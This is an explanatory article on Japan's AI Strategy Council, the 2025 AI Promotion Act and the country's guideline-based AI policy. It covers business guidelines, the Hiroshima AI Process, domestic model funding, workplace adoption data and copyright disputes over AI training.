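# Japan's AI Strategy Council and generative AI policy

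## How the council was set up, who sat on it and what replaced it

The AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議) was a panel of eight outside experts that advised the Japanese government on artificial intelligence (AI) from May 2023 to 2025. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's government created the council about six months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. That chatbot made generative AI (software that produces text, images and other content on request) familiar to the public.

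The council had no legal powers, but the government acted on its advice. In May 2023 it issued its first policy statement, the Tentative Summary of AI Issues. In February 2025 the council and a study group under it delivered the interim report that led to Japan's first general AI law, the AI Promotion Act. Parliament passed the Act, which contains no penalties, on 28 May 2025. A headquarters made up of cabinet ministers then took charge of AI policy, and all eight council members moved to a new panel that advises the headquarters.

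### Soft law, hard law and the earlier bodies

Most disputes about Japanese AI policy are about whether to use hard law or soft law. Hard law is legislation with duties that a court or regulator can enforce. Soft law is guidance that nobody can be punished for ignoring, such as a ministry's guidelines for business.

Japan had settled on soft law for AI before ChatGPT. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for an American research institute, dates the choice to January 2022, when the economy ministry published non-binding guidelines on AI governance. Ichikawa argues that the approach may work in Japan because most companies there accept such norms as part of their relations with government. But guidelines often do not reach small and medium-sized firms, and people with bad intentions will not follow them. Where a malfunction could injure someone, as in medical care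 or autonomous driving, officials reviewed the existing binding rules and in some cases changed them.

Earlier policy had concentrated on research and industry. In March 2019 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, published the non-binding Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. The government's AI strategy of June 2019 dealt mainly with training people and funding research, and the April 2022 revision dealt mainly with putting AI to use. By Ichikawa's count, sentences on governance made up 2.5 percent of the 2022 strategy, compared with 24 percent of Britain's 2021 strategy and 65 percent of a 2020 European Union white paper. The British figure is the fairer comparison, since the European paper was largely about regulation.

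The AI Strategy Implementation Council wrote the 2019 strategy. According to the Cabinet Office's *第８回 イノベーション政策強化推進のための有識者会議「ＡＩ戦略」（AI 戦略実行会議） 議事要旨* (2021), the minutes of a September 2021 meeting, it had three members: Yuichiro Anzai, a former president of Keio University, as chair; Hiroaki Kitano of Sony; and Atsushi Shinjo, a Keio professor. At that meeting, they approved another group, led by Kitano, to work on a new strategy.

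In 2023 the government reorganised the Implementation Council into the AI Strategy Council. The new council kept the old one's formal title, an expert panel on "AI Strategy" for strengthening innovation policy, but all its members except Kitano were new.

### The founding in spring 2023

Politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) were already consulting some future council members. The LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), a summary of party proposals from April 2023, quotes Matsuo's view that ChatGPT would probably affect nearly all white-collar work. In the same document, Kitano compared the moment to the invention of the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet.

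The government first planned an AI Strategy Team of officials from several ministries, which the Yomiuri newspaper reported on 22 April. The Asia Business Daily relayed the story in *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread*, explaining that civil servants were starting to use ChatGPT and that there were doubts about the accuracy of its answers and the safety of confidential information.

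The team first met on 24 April, for 25 minutes. Hideki Murai, a special adviser to the prime minister, led it. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), list officials from the communications, education and economy ministries, the Digital Agency, the cybersecurity centre and the privacy regulator, among others. They discussed precautions for using generative AI, how each ministry might use it, and preparations for the G7, which Japan chaired that year.

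Kishida announced the council on 9 May, at a meeting with six people in their thirties and forties who worked in AI. He said the government would weigh AI's potential and risks, and that the main difficulty would be keeping pace with the field, Jiji Press reported in *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023).

The council met two days later at the prime minister's office, for forty minutes. In an issues paper prepared for the meeting, *AIを巡る主な論点*, Cabinet Office officials asked whether Japan was falling behind in using and building AI, how the country should obtain skilled people, computing power and data, and whether existing laws could deal with leaks, disinformation and threats to intellectual property. Kishida told the members that Japan had to show leadership on AI as head of the G7, The Japan Times reported.

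Members' opinions at this meeting were more varied than simple support for guidelines. *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023), which the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) translated from a science newspaper, reports one view that arguing for either law enforcement or self-regulation alone would be unproductive, and another that technology might develop faster than any regulation. It also reports a complaint that the budget process is too slow for a field that changes within months, because ministries request money for a research project in the summer and start the project the following year.

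### The eight members

The Cabinet Office's *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿*, the membership list for the first meeting, has these names and occupations:

- Yutaka Matsuo (chair), professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo
- Arisa Ema, associate professor at the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives
- Yoshihiro Kawahara, professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo
- Shinichi Yamaguchi, associate professor at the Center for Global Communications of the International University of Japan
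- Atsushi Okada, lawyer at the firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto
- Hiroaki Kitano, chief executive of Sony Research
- Yohei Sadoshima, president of Cork, an agency for manga artists and other creators
- Kunihiro Tanaka, president of Sakura Internet, a cloud and data-centre company

Ministers attended the council's meetings but were not members. Sanae Takaichi attended as minister for science and technology policy, and was prime minister by the time the government took up revision of the AI law in 2026.

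Half the members were academics, three of them from one university, and three members ran companies. No member came from a consumer organisation or a trade union. Sadoshima, who heads a company that works with creators, came closest to representing them. Some members had a business interest in the subject. Tanaka's company, for example, sells computing power, whose supply was on the agenda from the first meeting. This is not evidence that any member acted improperly, and employment is a poor guide to what people argued. At the first meeting of the successor panel in 2025, for instance, Tanaka called for clearer duties on large platforms that use copyrighted content.

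Matsuo held several other posts while chairing the council. His May 2024 slides, *生成AIの動向と日本の展望* (Matsuo, 2024), list him as chair of the Japan Deep Learning Association since 2017 and an outside director of SoftBank Group, the technology investment company, since 2019. The association, which promotes the use of deep learning (the technique behind most current AI), also took part in the council's work on legislation through its executive director, Ryutaro Okada, who joined the study group on a possible AI law. Matsuo has since taken on another advisory role, as an expert member of the government's Japan Growth Strategy Council. AI and semiconductors come first among that council's 17 areas for investment, according to Matsuo Lab's *The materials of the “Japan Growth Strategy Council” (1st meeting)*.

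### How advice became policy

The council's authority came from a decision by ministers, not from a statute. In the Cabinet Office's *「イノベーション政策強化推進のための有識者会議」の設置について* (2018), ministers assigned expert panels of this kind to examine specialist questions for a ministerial council on innovation. The chief cabinet secretary, who headed that ministerial council, chose each panel's subject, members and chair. Meetings were closed unless the chair decided otherwise. The chair published a record afterwards and could withhold parts of it.

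Once the members had given their views, the AI Strategy Team picked out the issues that needed action, and ministries wrote the policies. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' chart of the new arrangements, *新たなＡＩの検討体制*, shows that the results were to go into the government's annual Integrated Innovation Strategy, its annual guidelines for economic and fiscal policy, and Japan's position in talks on international rules.

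The process could move fast, and the council took up the Tentative Summary at its second meeting, on 26 May 2023, fifteen days after its first. According to the Cabinet Office's *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the members met with ministers for an hour that evening and then for two more hours without them. Ichikawa writes that in June the council told the communications and economy ministries to merge their separate AI guidelines and update them for generative AI. The ministries published the resulting AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024.

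It is hard to say how much of this was due to the experts. Ichikawa points out that the government's AI expertise is mainly in those same two ministries, and that the Cabinet Office depends on staff they lend it for short periods. The Cabinet Office provided the council's secretariat, so officials from the two ministries were well placed to influence both the papers the council discussed and the policies that followed.

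### From Kishida to Ishiba

The same eight people were still on the council at its tenth meeting, in 2024. That July, as the government considered legislation, the council prepared to set up the AI Policy Study Group (AI制度研究会). The draft decision, the Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩ制度研究会」の設置について（案）* (2024), names fourteen members. Matsuo, the chair, was the only one from the council. The deputy chair was Akiko Murakami, head of the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government-backed body that evaluates AI safety. Unlike the council, the group included someone from an association of consumer advisers, Yuka Kakinuma.

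Shigeru Ishiba replaced Kishida as prime minister in October 2024 and kept the council. At its meeting that December, he promised an AI legal system that would be a model for the world. The council and the study group finished their interim report in February 2025. Ministers received it on 21 February at a meeting conducted in writing, according to the Cabinet Office's *第２１回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議 議事要旨* (2025). The cabinet approved the bill later that month.

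The council's 14th and apparently last meeting was on 2 June 2025, five days after the Act passed. It lasted half an hour, and five of the eight members attended. According to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), Ishiba said the government would set up a headquarters and a new expert body by the autumn, and asked the members to keep helping through that body.

### The headquarters and the expert panel

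The Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025, and the AI Strategy Headquarters held its first meeting on 12 September. The prime minister leads the headquarters and every cabinet minister is a member, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略本部（第１回）議事概要* (2025). Also on 12 September, the headquarters created a meeting of senior officials, chaired by the minister for AI, to coordinate the ministries.

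Outside experts now advise through the AI Strategy Expert Panel (人工知能戦略専門調査会). Its tasks are to examine the government's AI guidelines, its research and investigations, and the AI Basic Plan, the national plan the Act requires. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会の設置について（案）* (2025) ties these tasks to particular articles of the Act. The table compares the two arrangements.

| | Under the council, 2023–2025 | Since September 2025 |
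|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Ministerial council on innovation, under the chief cabinet secretary | AI Strategy Headquarters, under the prime minister |
| Officials | AI Strategy Team; from December 2024 also a larger inter-ministry meeting | AI Strategy Promotion Council, under the minister for AI |
| Outside experts | AI Strategy Council, eight members | AI Strategy Expert Panel, 16 members |
| Choice of experts | The chief cabinet secretary chose the members and the chair | The prime minister appoints the members, who elect a chair |

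The membership changed much less than the structure. The Cabinet Office's membership list for the panel, *人工知能戦略専門調査会 委員名簿*, includes all eight founding members of the council, among them Atsushi Okada. Five more members came from the study group, including Murakami. The other three work in business: Ren Ito, a co-founder of the AI company Sakana AI; Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA; and Masaya Mori of the advertising group Hakuhodo DY. Kakinuma did not join the panel, so it has no member from a consumer organisation. The members elected Matsuo as chair at the first meeting, on 19 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回） 議事概要* (2025).

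Matsuo still chaired the panel at its sixth meeting, on 26 June 2026, which six of the council's founding members attended. The panel met again on 26 October, and its papers included plans for three working groups. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026), a news report based on those papers, lists Matsuo in the group that will choose indicators of progress under the AI Basic Plan. Mori belongs to a group on work, education and the effects of AI on mind and body. The third group, whose seven members include the University of Tokyo professor Joji Shishido, will consider changes to the law, including the AI Promotion Act, in case misuse or unexpected behaviour of highly capable AI endangers lives.

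## The council's case: promote AI through guidelines and existing law

In the Tentative Summary of May 2023, Matsuo and the council's other seven members argued that Japan should build and use generative AI quickly, deal with the risks mainly through existing laws, and consider new measures where those laws fell short. They thought government "guardrails" would also help promote AI, because companies and the public would use it more readily with protections in place.

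### Why the members thought generative AI suited Japan

The council's members began their case with Japan's three decades of missed growth. Japan had turned the combustion engine into a world-leading car industry, but it fell behind on the internet because it was slow to make decisions and invested too little. The members thought Japan could still compete in generative AI because the technology was new and open research allowed small companies and latecomers to enter the field.

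The council's best argument was that Japan's working population is shrinking fast, so each worker has to produce more. Its members thought the need for AI across society was beyond dispute. They expected large gains in manufacturing, finance and medicine, where some businesses had made poor use of digital technology.

They acknowledged that Japan had developed few large generative models, but judged it about as technically advanced as other countries, except the United States and China. They also counted on public goodwill toward AI, since Japanese people had grown up with friendly fictional robots such as Doraemon and Astro Boy.

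The members cited no survey for that goodwill. In 2025, the government gave two reasons for needing an AI law: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many people were uneasy about it. Watanabe's *AIの現状と課題* (2025), a set of slides that draws on Cabinet Office material, includes both reasons. Matsuo had told a Japan Economic Foundation roundtable in April 2024 that Japan was "completely behind" in the digital field. Matsuo said a country in that position should keep making the best moves and wait for an opportunity.

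The council's members supported promoting AI even though Japan was behind, because they also saw risks in not using it. If Japan took no part in developing AI, it would struggle to understand the technology's dangers. It would pay more to foreign suppliers, adding to a digital trade deficit that the members put at 4 trillion yen, and those suppliers might stop providing the service. Japan's productivity would also fall behind that of countries whose companies adopted AI.

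### Existing law first

The members adopted three basic principles. Japan should play a leading role in making international rules, deal with AI's risks while promoting its use, and respond quickly and flexibly with the help of developers, service providers and users. They then listed seven risks and proposed a first response to each.

| Risk | First response |
|---|---|
| Leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data | Developers and providers disclose how they handle data |
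| Easier and more sophisticated crime | Police and courts apply existing laws on fraud, hacking, weapons and drugs |
| Disinformation that destabilises society | Courts apply existing offences such as defamation; researchers develop detection tools |
| More sophisticated cyberattacks | The government collects and shares information on attacks; defenders use AI too |
| Misuse in schools, such as AI-written homework | The education ministry issues guidelines |
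| Copyright infringement | The government explains current law, then examines the open questions with experts |
| Unemployment | The government studies the effects and supports retraining |

The council proposed much the same sequence throughout. Developers, providers and users would first assess their own risks and follow existing laws and guidelines. If the existing rules were adequate, ministries would publicise them. If the rules might be inadequate, the government would study what other countries were doing and consider a response. The members did not propose a new regulator.

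The council's members favored guidelines and existing law mainly because the future of AI was uncertain. Nobody knew, for instance, whether one general system would dominate the market or whether medicine, law and other fields would each have their own. They wanted rules that were predictable enough for business and flexible enough to change. They warned against treating hard law and soft law as an either-or choice. They also expected new technology to solve some of the problems, as spam filters had done for email.

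Murakami, the head of AISI, said at the 2024 roundtable that time passes between a law being issued and being enforced, whereas the government can update guidelines as the technology changes. Murakami added that complete freedom might frighten companies, and that guidelines help by showing them how far they can safely go.

According to Matsuo, lawyers at companies could not rule out that a language model trained on personal information was itself personal information, so the employee in charge could do nothing. Matsuo wanted the government to set precedents so that individual employees would not have to take responsibility. This is a good argument for official guidance, but a court may still disagree with a ministry's reading of the law.

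The council's members asked developers to disclose how they handle data, but noted that checking whether a developer strictly kept to its rules might be hard in practice. They suggested looking at third-party certification and audits, without saying who would require them.

### The AI Guidelines for Business

The main domestic result of this approach is the AI Guidelines for Business. The communications and economy ministries consulted more than 100 experts through a shared mailing list, according to Chizuru Suga, an economy ministry official at the roundtable. The council discussed the guidelines on 21 December 2023 (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *AI Strategy Council*, 2023), and the ministries published the first version on 19 April 2024.

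In their voluntary guidelines, the ministries ask every business to apply seven principles: human-centred use, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. They also expect businesses to work with the rest of society on education, fair competition and innovation. Separate chapters cover developers, which build AI systems; providers, which offer services that contain them; and business users, which use those services in their work. Companies that deal with the most advanced systems have extra duties, taken from the Hiroshima AI Process.

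The ministries have revised the guidelines about once a year. Version 1.2, of 31 March 2026, was the first to define AI agents (systems that act on their own to reach a goal) and physical AI (systems that control machines such as robots), but it did not make clear who should take which precautions. On 30 October officials proposed dividing the precautions by role in an update due in late March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). The table gives three examples from their draft.

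| Precaution | Developer | Provider | Business user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit an agent's access | Restrict the data the model can refer to | Grant the fewest possible tools and permissions | Check regularly that the agent stays within its permissions |
| Detect and stop abnormal behaviour | Build in a "circuit breaker" that halts the agent | Monitor the whole service | Set out the steps for stopping the agent |
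| Keep a person involved in decisions | Design the model with human approval in mind | Supply functions such as approval requests in chat | Design the approval procedure |

For physical AI the officials listed emergency stop buttons, safety devices that work independently of the software, and testing in simulation.

A company that buys an agent would know from such a list what it must arrange itself. But the list for users is long, and 日本時事新聞 questions whether small companies and local governments could manage it. The ministries' advisers had already asked for guidelines that beginners could use, according to March 2026 slides from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the economy ministry.

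Of the companies surveyed in October and November 2025, 81 percent knew of the guidelines and 46 percent used them, up from 40 percent a year earlier. The companies belonged to five industry bodies, including the Japan Deep Learning Association, so the figures for Japanese business as a whole are probably lower. In October 2026 the ministries began a wider survey that includes local governments.

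Some businesses have built on the guidelines. The internet company LINE Yahoo consults them when it turns general policies into internal rules. ASPIC, an association of cloud companies, set up a certification scheme in 2026 in which a third party checks what providers disclose, such as which model a service uses and whether it trains on customers' data. The scheme resembles the outside checking the council had suggested, although a trade body runs it and the law does not require it.

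### The Hiroshima AI Process

Governments did most of the international work. In the Tentative Summary the council advised Japan to lead the discussion and offered to contribute. By then G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, had told their ministers to discuss generative AI and report back within the year. The moderator of the 2024 roundtable introduced the council as the body that compiled the Hiroshima AI Process, but Suga credited Kishida's initiative and the communications ministry's earlier work in international talks on AI.

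Japan had experience in international talks on AI. It joined the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that promotes trustworthy AI, at its launch in 2020. It hosted the partnership's Tokyo summit in November 2022 and then chaired the partnership for a year. Tokyo also has one of the partnership's support centres for experts, as described in the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025).

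In October 2023 the G7 leaders welcomed eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, along with a voluntary code of conduct. Under the principles listed in Watanabe's slides, developers should assess risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards, publish what a system can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and protect their systems against intruders and insiders. Where technically possible, they should also help users recognise AI-made content.

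That December the G7 applied these principles, where relevant, to everyone who builds or uses AI. It added a twelfth principle, on responsible use, which includes improving people's digital skills. The principles and the code became the main parts of what *Economic Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls the Comprehensive Policy Framework.

Japan then looked for support outside the G7. In May 2024 Kishida announced the Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that endorse the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process. It started with more than 49 members, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. By March 2026 it had 66 countries and regions, and 38 companies and other organisations had joined a Partners' Community, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

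In 2024 G7 members asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot* (2024), a summary from Italy's G7 presidency. The OECD launched a reporting system on 7 February 2025. Companies answer questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks and mark the origin of AI-made content, and the OECD publishes their answers.

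Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that promised to take part in the framework. Seven are Japanese, and the others include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By late 2025 the total had reached 24, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a site run by a Mexican university. The Friends Group had more than twice that many member countries. A government can endorse general principles with little effort, while a company that reports has to describe its own practices in public.

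In September 2025 the OECD published a study of the reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?* It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave (summarised in Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, 2025). The findings rely on the companies' own descriptions, and companies with good practices have more reason to volunteer. The OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. The OECD launched a revised reporting system on 2 June 2026 and asked for reports by 1 September for its next review.

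### Computing power and domestic models

The Tentative Summary called supplying computing power and data the government's most important task in AI development. Japanese developers needed far more computing power than they could get, and other countries were competing for it. The summary also asked for energy-saving chips, better use of electricity at regional data centres, and more data in Japanese, with national research institutes leading the work. It said that private companies should build the models, that officials should avoid slowing them down, and that developers should accept more responsibility for transparency and reliability in return for public support. This gives the government some influence over safety without a new law, since it can attach conditions to grants.

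By Watanabe's figures, Japan's AI budget, including supplementary budgets, rose from 158 billion yen in fiscal 2022 to 432 billion in fiscal 2023, then fell to 283 billion in fiscal 2024. (Japan's fiscal year begins in April.) The fiscal 2023 total was about the same as in fiscal 2020, before the council existed. In November 2024 the government decided on more than 10 trillion yen of public support for AI and semiconductors up to fiscal 2030. The amount for AI alone cannot be determined from this combined total.

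The economy ministry's GENIAC programme helps Japanese developers obtain computing power for their models. The ministry and NEDO, a public research funding agency, also run a GENIAC prize for AI applications. The air-conditioner maker Daikin won first place for a system that checks video of engineers at work and alerts them if they have missed a step in an inspection or repair, according to the 2026 white paper of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The award is evidence that the system is useful, but it doesn't show how Japanese models compare with foreign ones.

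The economy ministry made a larger commitment on 30 June 2026, when it selected a SoftBank-led group to develop a domestic model (News On Japan, *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*). The support could reach 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years, according to Chen's *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (2026). The first 387.3 billion yen is for fiscal 2026, and later payments depend on progress.

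The group's company, Noetra, has 44 investors, led by Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. It plans to build a reasoning model in phases from fiscal 2026, a model that handles text, images, video and audio by fiscal 2028, and AI that interprets physical surroundings by fiscal 2030. Robots are the main target. The government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots operating by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026).

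It is too early to judge the project by its results. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) gives a timetable but no test scores, and Noetra does not expect its own computing centre to open until June 2028. The centre will use about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia. If the project succeeds, Japan will depend less on foreign models, as the council wanted, but it will still depend on foreign chips.

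Size is another difficulty. Watanabe argued in September 2025 that Japan was struggling to compete in building ever larger general models. He saw possibilities in small but capable models, and in specialised systems for industries with good data. Noetra's focus on robots fits part of that advice, since Japanese manufacturers have relevant data and experience, but its spending on general models is riskier.

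### AI in government offices

The council wanted ministries to be early users of generative AI, to save staff time, improve services and set an example. By late May 2023, several ministries were running trials that used only public information. The AI Strategy Team was checking how the main suppliers handled data, and officials were planning workshops for staff.

The Digital Agency later took responsibility for guidelines on how ministries buy and use generative AI, and it now plans to extend them to AI agents. Under its proposal, a staff member would have to confirm any action that cannot be undone, such as a payment. In October 2026, Cabinet Office officials described a more ambitious goal for 2030, in which AI would help identify people who need support and offices would provide that support without waiting for them to apply.

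### How widely people use AI at work

The council wanted AI to raise productivity across the economy, and a first test is whether workplaces use it. In July 2025 a research institute, 情報通信総合研究所, surveyed 96,156 workers online, and the Cabinet Office calculated the share whose workplaces had adopted generative AI. 日本時事新聞 published the results:

| Industry | Workplace adoption |
|---|---|
| Information and communications | 46.8% |
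| Finance | 38.5% |
| Manufacturing | 30.5% |
| Public administration | 25.6% |
| Construction | 17.7% |
| Logistics and transport | 12.4% |
| Health and care | 8.9% |

These results fit poorly with the council's argument about labour, because adoption was lowest in industries with severe staff shortages. The Cabinet Office also defined adoption broadly, counting workplaces that were only testing AI or that let interested employees use it.

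However, the survey cannot show whether the policy worked. It covers only one month, so it does not show a trend, and nobody knows what adoption would have been under stricter rules or larger subsidies. Adoption differs between industries partly because a chatbot can do more of a programmer's job than a nurse's. The survey was also conducted before the 2025 Act took full effect.

The communications ministry's company surveys can be compared over time, and they are more encouraging. In its 2026 white paper, the ministry reported that 86.4 percent of Japanese respondents said their companies used generative AI for at least one task, up from 55.2 percent a year earlier. The ministry left out people who did not know their company's policy on AI. If all of them worked for companies without AI, the latest figure would be about 80 percent, which would still be a large rise.

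Japan remained slightly behind the other countries in the survey, the United States (90.9 percent), Germany (91.6 percent) and China (98.1 percent). Germany is subject to the EU's binding AI Act, and China has binding rules on generative AI. These countries differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of regulation, but the figures don't support the idea that light rules alone lead to wider use.

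Japanese companies also tended to use AI less systematically. Among respondents whose companies had not banned it, 27.0 percent in Japan reported no organised effort to change work with AI, compared with 1.4 percent in the United States. Writing minutes and emails was the most common use in Japan, and saving time was the most commonly expected benefit.

The expert panel's working group on indicators is due to choose them by the end of March 2027. One question is how to measure changes in work and organisations as well as the adoption rate.

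## The case for stronger protection of creators, personal data and the public

Illustrators, newspaper publishers and the animation industry are among the main critics of relying on guidelines and existing law. They argue that the law protects people in principle, but that someone whose work goes into an AI system often cannot find out how the company used it, let alone prove it in court. They want companies to disclose their training data, and the newspaper publishers want legislation if companies refuse.

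In the Tentative Summary, the council's members warned that AI might cause so many copyright infringements that individual rights holders would struggle to resolve them. But they wanted the government to explain the current law first, and they left experts to consider questions such as when training unreasonably harms rights holders.

### What Article 30-4 permits

Copying a work onto a computer to train a model is reproduction, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act removes that requirement if the purpose is not for anyone to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in the work. One example in the article is data analysis, which means extracting, comparing or classifying elements from a large number of works. A person who runs software over ten thousand novels to measure which words occur together does not enjoy them the way a person reading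 for the story does.

Japan introduced its first copyright exception for data analysis in 2009, before any other country, and widened it in 2018. *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan* (Ueno, 2024) calls the country a "Paradise for Machine learning". Companies may use the exception for profit, copyright owners cannot opt out, and developers do not need lawful access to the work.

Article 30-4 does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the nature of the work and the circumstances. The clearest case is a developer copying, without paying, a database that its owner sells for data analysis.

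The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, asked an expert subcommittee to work out how these rules apply to generative AI. It did not want to wait for court rulings to accumulate, according to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*. The subcommittee, which included Ueno, received 24,938 public comments and in March 2024 published its interpretation, which does not bind the courts.

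### One artist's drawings

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows a company to copy an illustrator's online drawings, along with millions of other pictures, to train a general image model, and the illustrator cannot refuse.

Suppose a company trains a finished model further on the 300 drawings so that the model will reproduce the illustrator's characters. The company is analysing data, but it also wants people to enjoy the illustrator's expression. Under the 2024 interpretation, Article 30-4 does not apply when the two purposes coexist, so the company generally needs permission.

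The hardest case is a company that trains a model on the same 300 drawings to make new pictures in the illustrator's style, without reproducing any drawing or character. Copyright protects expression, not style. Most of the subcommittee thought Article 30-4 would still apply, even if the new pictures took the illustrator's customers, but several members argued that this loss of demand could count as harm to a copyright owner's "interests". The subcommittee repeatedly revised its passage on this case and recorded the minority's view in the main text, which it did nowhere else.

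Ueno sides with the majority. He argues that copyright does not protect an artist against competition from similar styles, so losing customers to such competition cannot be an unreasonable harm under the Act. He compares this to a programmer studying a rival's software and writing a competing program from the same unprotected algorithms. He also worries that the minority's reading would discourage specialised models. His first argument is strong as a reading of the Act, but it means that better enforcement would not help the illustrator in this case and Parliament would have to change the law.

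A court would also have to decide what the company intended, and the best evidence of that is inside the company, where the illustrator cannot see it. Under the 2024 interpretation, occasional close copies do not normally show that a model's developer had an enjoyment purpose, but close copies that appear "remarkably frequently" may count as evidence of one. The draft interpretation lacked the word "remarkably". Ueno pressed for a stricter test because developers might otherwise feel forced to prevent even frequent copies.

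Lawful training does not make every output lawful. An output infringes copyright if it is similar to an existing work and relies on it, and a court would ordinarily presume reliance if the model was trained on the work. The user who generates the output is usually the infringer. The company behind the model may also be liable, especially if the model often produces infringing material, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by the Tokyo law firm Abe, Ikubo & Katayama. An illustrator therefore has a strong reason to ask whether their drawings were in the training data.

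### The creators' and publishers' objections

The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association has put the objection most fully. In slides for a government hearing in April 2026, it argued that law, technology and contracts all fail for related reasons:

- AI produces material too quickly and in too great a volume for publishers to sue over each infringement, and publishers have trouble collecting evidence.
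- Publishers use robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone, but some AI companies ignore it, disguise their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) or get the data from someone else.
- Publishers cannot see how companies use their articles, and companies have little reason to pay for what they can take without asking.

Animation and film companies have a similar complaint. The Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), an anti-piracy trade body, has been in talks with OpenAI about its video generator Sora 2. At the same hearing, CODA compared Japanese rights holders facing American AI developers to a Little League team playing major leaguers, according to the minutes of AI時代の知的財産権検討会 (2026), the government's study group on intellectual property and AI. It said that foreign companies were reading Article 30-4 too broadly, and asked the government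 to remind them that training with an enjoyment purpose is illegal. CODA added that it opposes new technology only where creative work is not respected.

Many individual artists had closed social media accounts or deleted their work to keep it out of training data, according to a comment that officials summarised at the hearing. An illustrator who does this loses a place to find customers.

The newspaper association also complains that publishers cannot block Google's AI search without blocking its ordinary search, which brings readers to news sites. On 20 April 2026 the association said Google might be abusing its dominant position in breach of the Antimonopoly Law, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese newspaper group demands government build system for blocking AI searches* (2026). The Japan Fair Trade Commission had begun a survey on the issue in December 2025. If the commission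 acts, competition law may help publishers where copyright law has not.

### The code of August 2026

On 25 August 2026 the government responded with another piece of soft law, a code in which it asks generative AI companies to publish an outline of their training data and methods (Jiji Press, *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*, 2026). A company that accepts the code can follow each principle or explain why it does not.

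The code has three principles. Companies should publish information about their models, data and crawlers, and about how they protect intellectual property. They should answer rights holders who are preparing legal action and want to know whether the training data includes a particular web address. They should also answer users who have generated something that resembles an existing work and want to check whether the model was trained on that work.

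The answers may be less useful than they sound. Under the government's draft of 18 August, companies need only check information they can easily access. An illustrator could typically learn whether a crawler had collected from a website, but not whether it had taken a particular drawing. CODA and the newspaper association had asked that companies confirm whether the work itself was in the data. Users must promise not to use the answers to start a lawsuit. Officials publish a list of participating companies but do not check what they submit.

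The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents makers of business software, wanted the government to drop both kinds of inquiry. It said that models do not store their training data, so nobody can trace an output back to a single web address. Atsushi Okada, the lawyer who had sat on the AI Strategy Council, asked the BSA whether such tracing was always impossible or possible in some cases. The BSA's objection only partly answers the creators' request, because a company that has kept its collection records can look up a web address in them without tracing anything through the model.

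The government kept the inquiries but made other concessions. In its comments of 20 August, the BSA welcomed a much narrower scope and clearer statements that the code is not binding and does not force companies to reveal trade secrets.

Some industry critics doubted that the code would work. At the April hearing, the Japan Intellectual Property Association said that a company facing a lawsuit has little incentive to volunteer damaging information. The newspaper association shared this worry and concluded that the government should quickly consider legislation if influential foreign companies ignore the code. Fukui, a study group member, suggested that even a minimal change in the law might make the code far more effective.

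The BSA's best argument against going further was that developers choose countries with predictable rules. It said that if Japan became less attractive, companies would train less on Japanese data and Japanese consumers would get worse products. That is a real risk for a country trying to catch up. But the EU already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and can fine those that don't. Large developers that sell there have to prepare some of this information anyway, although Japan's code asks for more of it to be public.

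### Voices, faces and false information

Copyright does not protect a voice or a face. The problem is especially visible in Japan because its animation and games industries depend on voice actors, and people now use AI to make well-known actors "sing" songs they never recorded. In August 2026 a Ministry of Justice study group confirmed that existing rights over a person's likeness also cover the voice.

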